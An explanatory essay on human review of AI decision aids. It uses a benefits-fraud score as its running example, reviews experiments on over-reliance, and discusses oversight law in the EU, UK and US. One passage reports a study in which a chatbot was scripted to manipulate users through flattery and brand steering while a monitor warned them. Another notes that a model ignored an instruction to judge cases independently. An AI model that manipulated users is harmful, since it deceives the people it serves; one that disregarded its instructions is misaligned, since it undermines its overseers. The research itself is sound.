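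The benefits office should therefore prefer explanations that point staff to evidence, such as "tenancy agreement unsigned, page 3", over general accounts of why a claimant seems risky. Feature weights are more useful to the software's auditors, who have time to compare thousands of claims and can use the weights to spot when the software penalises something it shouldn't. A claimant needs an explanation to dispute the decision, which is a good reason to give her one even if explanations never make caseworkers more accurate.

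## How the timing and form of advice change reliance

The benefits office could change how caseworkers use the fraud score without changing the model. It could hide the score until the caseworker has read the file, show how confident the software is, add a warning, or show documents instead of a verdict. Researchers have tested versions of all these changes. Most either increase or decrease how often people follow the software overall, and few help people tell right advice from wrong.

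### Judging the case first

People tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, a critique of risk ratings in psychiatry, warns that a "high risk" rating can influence a clinician's later dealings with a patient in this way. Similarly, a caseworker who sees a score of 83 before she opens the file may be suspicious of three changes of address that wouldn't otherwise have concerned her. If she has to record her own view before she sees the score, the score can't influence it.

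Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea along with two other "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements to make people think. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI, which recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested a swap and gave reasons. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion at once. Of the three forcing designs, one showed it only after people had made a decision, which they could then revise, another showed it after 30 seconds, and the third showed it when they clicked a button.

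When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People working without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, people did about equally well with the two kinds of design (56% and 57%), which implies that those using the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

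Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the more effective designs less. Their evidence is a correlation in which people who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The average ratings were close, at 3.62 out of 5 for forcing designs and 3.78 for ordinary ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People did find the forcing designs more complex. On one measure, the forcing designs helped only people who enjoy mental effort, but on the simpler measure of finding the right ingredient, they helped others nearly as much.

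Making people work harder isn't useful in itself. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, that withheld part of an explanation so that people would have to think about the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, and a full explanation probably makes the answers to such tasks easy to check.

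### Professionals who judge first

Professionals also rely on AI less if they judge first, but this doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first took no extra time. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its results from the start did marginally better. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

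In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85% on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

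The doctors who answered first had to paste their answers into the chat along with the case. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. Answering first may have kept the doctors from anchoring on the AI's answer, but the AI may then have anchored on theirs. An office that wants a second opinion from a language model should give it the claim file without the caseworker's view.

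A small study of sleep specialists was more favourable to late advice. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. Their counts were more accurate when they used the AI afterwards as a quality check than when they had it from the start, but the check took longer and most of them preferred having help from the start. Besides being small, the study favours anyone who follows the AI, because the researchers judged accuracy against the same clinical standard they had used to train it.

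It is fairly well established that people rely more on AI advice when they see it before making their own judgment. Physicians in the dermatology experiment also deferred more when they saw the AI's narrative first. Judging first makes caseworkers less likely to accept the AI's score, which can improve decisions when they are more accurate than the AI but worsen them when they are less accurate.

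### Keeping the two judgements separate

People who have already committed to an answer can be very hard to persuade. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right and kept their answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

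Berger and colleagues propose that people shouldn't see the advice at all. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the AI. If their errors are unrelated, the final decision is right with probability

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*.

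The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If caseworkers are right on 80% of claims and the software on 90%, the total is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8%. A caseworker who decides first, then sees the score and changes her mind at the rates above would be right 84.5% of the time, less often than the software alone.

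In the real data, the scheme beat ordinary advice in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It gained less than in the example partly because people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the scheme was therefore about 12 points less accurate than people with ordinary advice, and it was more accurate overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time. A benefits office that cares most about wrongly frozen payments might not want the scheme, despite its higher overall accuracy.

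The scheme also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so part of its advantage may come from the extra labour. Berger and colleagues calculated its results by combining decisions people had already made alone, and nobody in these studies worked under the scheme.

### Showing how confident the system is

A system's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When the fraud software says it is 80% confident, for example, its recommendation should be right 80% of the time. Suppose it handles 1,000 claims as follows:

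| Stated confidence | Claims | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 700 | 679 | 21 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 61% | 100 | 61 | 39 |

These figures are calibrated, and they are useful because a caseworker who checks only the 300 less certain claims will come across 79 of the 100 errors. A screen that showed 90% for every claim would also be calibrated, since 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, but the caseworker would not know which files to check.

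Even a useful confidence score improves decisions only if the caseworker can judge the doubtful claims better than the software. In a 2020 income-prediction experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. A caseworker who has spoken to the claimant is more likely to have such knowledge than an online participant, who usually sees only the same table as the AI.

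People also respond to confidence figures that don't indicate whether an AI is right. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with a displayed certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty did not predict whether the AI was right. One verdict was "False" with 31% certainty. Few readers would guess that this figure came from a measure of the model's uncertainty other than the probability that the verdict was right. Readers who took it for that probability should have concluded that the claim was probably true.

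A confidence percentage is easy to add to the screen, but somebody has to test whether it is calibrated on the office's own claims. Users can't do this themselves. One participant in *Engaging with AI* (2025) said, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level".

### Hedges and warnings

Language models can express uncertainty in words, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they systematically fail to do so, which leads people to over-rely on wrong answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

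A permanent warning is simpler because it doesn't depend on detecting when the model is uncertain. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate how many beans were in each of two photographed jars. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a permanent reminder to verify it, some saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer.

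These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely on the advice less, including when it was right. Only the standing reminder improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the advice. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used it well.

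A warning may work better if it appears only when something looks wrong. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A second program monitored the conversation. Without warnings, people chose the option the chatbot was pushing 71.7% of the time. With warnings they could dismiss, this fell to 53.7%. When they had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With only 30 people in each group, the study doesn't show that the written reply did harm, but it gives no reason to require one.

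These warnings were about manipulation, not honest mistakes. The measure counted only choices where the chatbot was steering people, so it can't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice. The monitoring program disagreed with the script on about a fifth of the chatbot's messages, mostly by raising alarms where the script contained no manipulation. A benefits office would have to count how many sound recommendations its caseworkers rejected because of such alarms.

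### Evidence in place of a verdict

Some researchers think AI should stop recommending answers and instead lay out the evidence for and against each possibility. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues is relevant to this idea but doesn't test it directly, because all participants could see both the AI's verdict and the evidence. The trust correlation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from the same experiment.

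Participants assessed eight claims each, with up to five minutes per claim. The screen showed the AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Participants could use the verdict or choose "do more research".

Participants used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly change either rate. People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 51.8%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people clicked on them 10% to 28% of the time. Putting documents on the same screen probably makes people more likely to open them, though participants also had little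 else to do during the five-minute task.

Explanations partly replaced reading. Among participants who received no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. Reading less saved effort and did no detectable harm here, but it could do harm if the explanation left out an important document. The researchers had also removed the source names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

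In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, perhaps because they didn't need its verdict. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to make people pay attention to the AI. The original version might be better for a benefits office that wants independent judgement.

The guidance without an answer in the experiment by Bo and colleagues is closer to a direct test. It helped people on both tasks keep their own right answers when the advice was wrong, but they needed significantly more time. Any benefit may also disappear once people no longer have the help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims, some with an AI that gave its answer first and some with one that showed evidence first.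 About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers. The evidence-first group did no better, and its odds of a right answer were about 21% lower, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

### Splitting the advice by source

Software that combines several kinds of data could show what it would recommend from each kind alone. The caseworker might see that the payslips point to "pay" and the address history to "investigate", and look more closely at the file because of the conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, and others saw all three. Half of each group also got written explanations.

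| | Combined advice only | With separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Right advice accepted when the assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice overridden when they agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Right advice accepted when they conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden when they conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% |

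Splitting the advice into two assessments led people to accept more of it, whether it was right or wrong, but only when the assessments agreed. Conflict between them should have been a useful warning, but it barely changed how much advice people accepted. The researchers had chosen cars for which the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could contain the same mistake.

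Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which amounts to roughly three percentage points in accuracy. The estimate only just passed a one-sided statistical test. Splitting the advice raised overall accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People in every group were right less than 67% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

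In a real system, conflict between sources may well predict errors, and an office could test this on past claims. If conflict does predict errors, the screen should show how often the software is wrong when its sources conflict, and perhaps display the separate assessments only in those cases. Participants in the car experiment did not have this error rate.

### From short experiments to thousands of files

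Buçinca and colleagues' participants judged 26 meals in about 15 minutes, and the car experiment had 16 listings. By contrast, a caseworker with four minutes per file handles about 100 claims a day and may stop noticing a warning within a week. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing designs can make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

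Small delays also add up. A 30-second wait would use an eighth of the caseworker's four minutes, and her manager would soon want it removed. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an expert who expects professionals to tolerate such friction in high-stakes work but thinks people usually abandon demanding systems when decisions are routine. Benefits work is both routine and high-stakes, so it's hard to know whether caseworkers would accept the delay.

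Staff can also get round a rule that they must judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. A caseworker could enter "pay" on every file to unlock the score and then follow it. Even in Everett and colleagues' one-hour sessions, with a facilitator present, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first broke this rule on at least one case. Staff also have less incentive to check the advice as errors become rare, and no screen design can replace that incentive.

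Training staff to recognise their own biases is an alternative to changing the screen, but results have been mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals who received such training made fewer diagnostic errors, and another study in which it made no difference to medical students' errors. Both used written or computer-based cases, not real patients.

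Feedback is probably the biggest difference between experiments and offices. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people predicting whether offenders would be rearrested learned the true outcome for the first 14. Other experiments gave no feedback but ended before anyone could form habits. A caseworker has years to form habits, and the feedback she gets is mostly one-sided. She will eventually find out if she has investigated an honest claimant, but she may never know if she has paid a fraudulent claim. She could therefore come to believe that the software raises too many false alarms, however many frauds it misses, and rearranging the screen would not correct that belief.

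## Human review as a legal safeguard

Many laws allow an organisation to use AI for serious decisions as long as a person has the final word. These laws assume that the person has the authority to reject a recommendation, can tell when it is wrong, and will then reject it. An employer can grant the authority with one sentence in the staff handbook, but the other two assumptions depend on what the person does in practice. A caseworker in a benefits office may be allowed to override an AI system's score of 83, but she may have no way of knowing that it is wrong, and overriding it adds ten minutes to her work.

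### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case against laws that require human review. It collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human review to be "meaningful". This generally means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

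Green found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people. Restrictions on fully automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because an official already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare agencies. Giving officials discretion often makes matters worse. American judges frequently overrode risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. On understanding the system, Green cites some of the same experiments in which explanations failed to help people spot errors.

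Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows the right answer in a bail decision. A judge who detains more people than the score suggests may be considering a factor the score omits, although that would hardly explain the racial gap. Green also mentions a study of a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many mistaken scores. So people can sometimes catch a system's errors, but an agency can't assume that its own staff will.

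Green's second criticism is that a nominal reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This made the detective what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had limited control over.

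Courts have also relied on human review as a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than the judge it has influenced.

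### Making the agency prove that review works

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the task and that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. At present, critics usually have to show that a system is causing harm, often without access to its records.

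The report would first consider how much a decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm could make most decisions that need little judgement if it is trustworthy, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them. Developers would test how people and the software work together, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring this after adoption.

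One reply is that Green gives up on reviewers too easily. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they set out conditions under which it could work. Reviewers need expertise, time, usable controls, clear responsibilities, and support from others who look at more than one case. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding on brain scans, a radiologist would check each scan, a senior colleague would audit diagnoses, and a safety officer would watch for declining accuracy. This division of work is sensible, but the framework is a proposal and doesn't show how many errors such a team would catch.

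The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement when an individual decision is made, and he too wants institutions to monitor systems over time. Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by how much it reduces harm, which is close to the evidence Green wants agencies to provide.

Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is often true of an unexplained score, but not of advice that is quick to verify, such as the routes in Vasconcelos's mazes or a note that a tenancy agreement is unsigned. Whether review works therefore depends partly on what the software gives the caseworker to check.

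A stronger objection to the burden of proof itself is that Green's default would leave unaided officials in charge without asking for any evidence about their accuracy, although they make mistakes too. If the software is better than they are, delaying its use until this is proven leads to more wrong decisions in the meantime. A fair test would compare the proposed arrangement with the existing one, including the errors each makes. Public approval also offers limited protection, since Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt. But a published description of its income averaging would have let outsiders find the flaw before the first debt notice went out.

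### Whether adding a person improves decisions

Many experiments bear on whether people improve on a machine's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the caseworker does.

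The analysis used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that accuracy in one experiment can be compared with quality ratings in another. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

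The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same interface and AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
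| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues speculate that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, this is a problem for governments, which often buy software because they think it is more accurate than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it.

The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, where people chose from fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and most of the legal rules concern decisions. The combinations did better on creative tasks such as writing text or making images (*g* = 0.19), but that gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

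Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect. The researchers warn that neither pattern shows cause and effect, and that they checked only 30 papers by hand at each automated stage.

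The 2024 results don't show that better models may lead to worse outcomes, although Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer this from them in *Humanwashing*. When the AI outperformed people, people working with it did worse than the AI alone but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.74). In the hotel experiment, AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, and their mistaken overrides reduced the possible gain by four percentage points.

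These averages also don't show that human review is worthless as a safeguard. They count every error equally, whereas a law may exist mainly to prevent a few very harmful ones. People may also want a person to hear their side even if that doesn't make the decision more accurate. But if a government defends human review by claiming that people make AI more accurate, these experiments, on average, contradict that claim.

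### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by what they are for. Deciding who receives public benefits is on the list. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
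- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Organisations that use such a system must also give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 doesn't say what share of errors an overseer should catch, so a developer could provide a warning, a manual and a stop button without anyone measuring whether overseers notice mistakes.

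These duties don't apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that amendments approved in June 2026 delayed them just before they were due to start in August. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the first date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that buys fraud software in 2027 might use it for nearly three years before the oversight rules apply.

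Until then, the main European protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their views and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

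Read literally, the word "solely" would let any organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, neither company would have been answerable under Article 22, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

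The judgment turns on a score's practical effect, regardless of who signs the decision letter. But the court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, so it is arguable whether the ruling covers an office that departs from the score in one case out of ten. It is also less clear how the ruling applies to an organisation that calculates its own scores.

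In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The benefits claimant could, for example, learn that she would have scored 53 with one change of address instead of three.

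In 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let companies automate decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could make them instead. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council had yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

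### The United Kingdom and the duty to inquire

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the new Article 22C has given people subject to significant, fully automated decisions the right to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome.

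Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful". The British data protection regulator has said that rubber-stamping a result doesn't count. The law also requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Both tests are hard to apply from outside. When Home Office officials accept IPIC's recommendations without recording reasons, as they reportedly do, a migrant's lawyer would struggle to show whether they studied the file first or never opened it.

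Huq argues that public authorities have another obligation, which applies whether or not a person was involved. It comes from a 1976 case in which the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council in Tameside to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether it could manage without them. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

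Applied to AI, this would require an official who relies heavily on a recommendation to inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. The benefits office would need some reason to think that its fraud score was suitable and reliable. A public authority would have to do more than a prosecutor, who can rely on the presumption that computers work correctly.

But courts rarely find a breach of the duty. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for authorities to decide how much to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is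 adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is not to know how reliable the system is.

Huq's argument would probably succeed against an office that had asked for no evidence at all, but is less likely to succeed against one that had accepted the vendor's accuracy figures without testing them on its own claims. Many respectable hospitals bought Epic's first sepsis model on much the same basis, so a judge might hesitate to say that no reasonable authority would do it. A claimant would also need to know that the office had used AI and be able to afford a court case. If she won, the office could often make further inquiries and reach the same decision.

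### The American dispute over "high-impact" AI

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. If an AI system is "high-impact", the agency must test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, arrange human oversight and give people a chance to appeal. An agency that can't see a vendor's code must test the system in other ways, for example by running cases through it. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the requirements, unless they had a waiver.

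Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. AI can meet this definition "whether there is or is not human oversight". The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including many in law enforcement and the detection of benefits fraud. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing by showing that a system doesn't meet the definition.

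The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often determined that AI uses presumed to be high-impact are not. Its January 2026 inventory of active AI uses listed 51 as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact "but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that immigration officers have used since June 2025. ELITE uses language models to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and officers use the results to decide which leads to pursue.

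DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives two reasons for the classification: the AI produces only addresses in a standard format, and officers "review and validate" the addresses before acting and base enforcement on a full investigation. The first reason has some force, because under the memorandum AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it. An address doesn't determine whether someone may stay in the country, but it may determine whose door officers knock on, and a mistake could bring them to the wrong family.

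The second reason is weaker because, under the memorandum, a system can be classified as high-impact even with human oversight. Review could still affect the classification if it made the AI's output unimportant to the decision. Officers can check an extracted address against the original warrant, which is much easier than judging a fraud score. The inventory entry, however, doesn't report how often they do this or how many wrong addresses they catch. Testing and monitoring would provide those figures, but the classification exempts ELITE from both.

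Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the appeal to human review a loophole and argues that people can't review an output independently once they have seen it. This is too strong, since the lung radiologists rejected some of the software's marks after going back to the scan. Froude also writes as if DHS had classified none of its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, but the department did include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by their faces.

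Froude gives a better example: DHS's surveillance towers, which use AI to detect people near the border and alert agents. DHS says the towers aren't high-impact because the AI "merely alerts". Agents can look at whatever a tower flags, but they can't watch the whole border themselves, so they won't know what it missed. The alerts also determine where armed agents go.

The dispute is partly about the phrase "a principal basis." Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that such a basis need only be an important factor, not the main one. The memorandum's wording supports this reading, since it refers to "a" rather than "the" principal basis. Just Security adds that neither OMB nor DHS had publicly explained the phrase, which also appeared in the Biden administration's rules, and that DHS had read it narrowly then as well.

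FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in its July 2026 update, DHS removed an identity-checking app for travellers from the high-impact class without giving a reason, and deleted the list of safeguards for it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, complained that "the file gets thinner" whenever DHS decides that a system is less risky. The department did explain another downgrade, and it moved an airport screening tool into the high-impact class.

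Classifying a system as high-impact didn't guarantee that safeguards were in place either. Agents had been using Mobile Fortify since May 2025, but in January 2026 its impact assessment was still unfinished and there was no appeal process. DHS generally filled in the missing information about its high-impact systems in July, three months after the deadline. M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a calculation like Robodebt's would not be covered, however much harm it did.

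### When a reviewer weakens the protection

| Rule | When the stricter duties apply | What adding a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody but the machine decides | Remove the decision from the rule, unless the reviewer draws strongly on a score |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No person is meaningfully involved | Remove the decision from the rule |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision | Nothing by itself, but DHS cites review as a reason for exemption |
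| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system has a listed high-risk use | Usually nothing, because the rule itself requires an overseer |

Under the first three rules, adding human review can leave people with less protection against the software's errors. Suppose the benefits office's software decides 1,000 claims a year by itself and gets 100 wrong. Under a rule like Article 22C, all 100 claimants can demand a human review and contest the result. The office then hires caseworkers who catch 20 of the errors and accept the other 80. If the caseworkers' involvement counts as meaningful, those 80 people lose these safeguards, although they keep whatever ordinary appeal the benefits system offers. If the caseworkers caught no errors but the office persuaded a regulator that their review was meaningful, all 100 people would be worse off than under full automation.

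Rules about compensation can create the same incentive. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU AI liability directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. They argue that this gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did.

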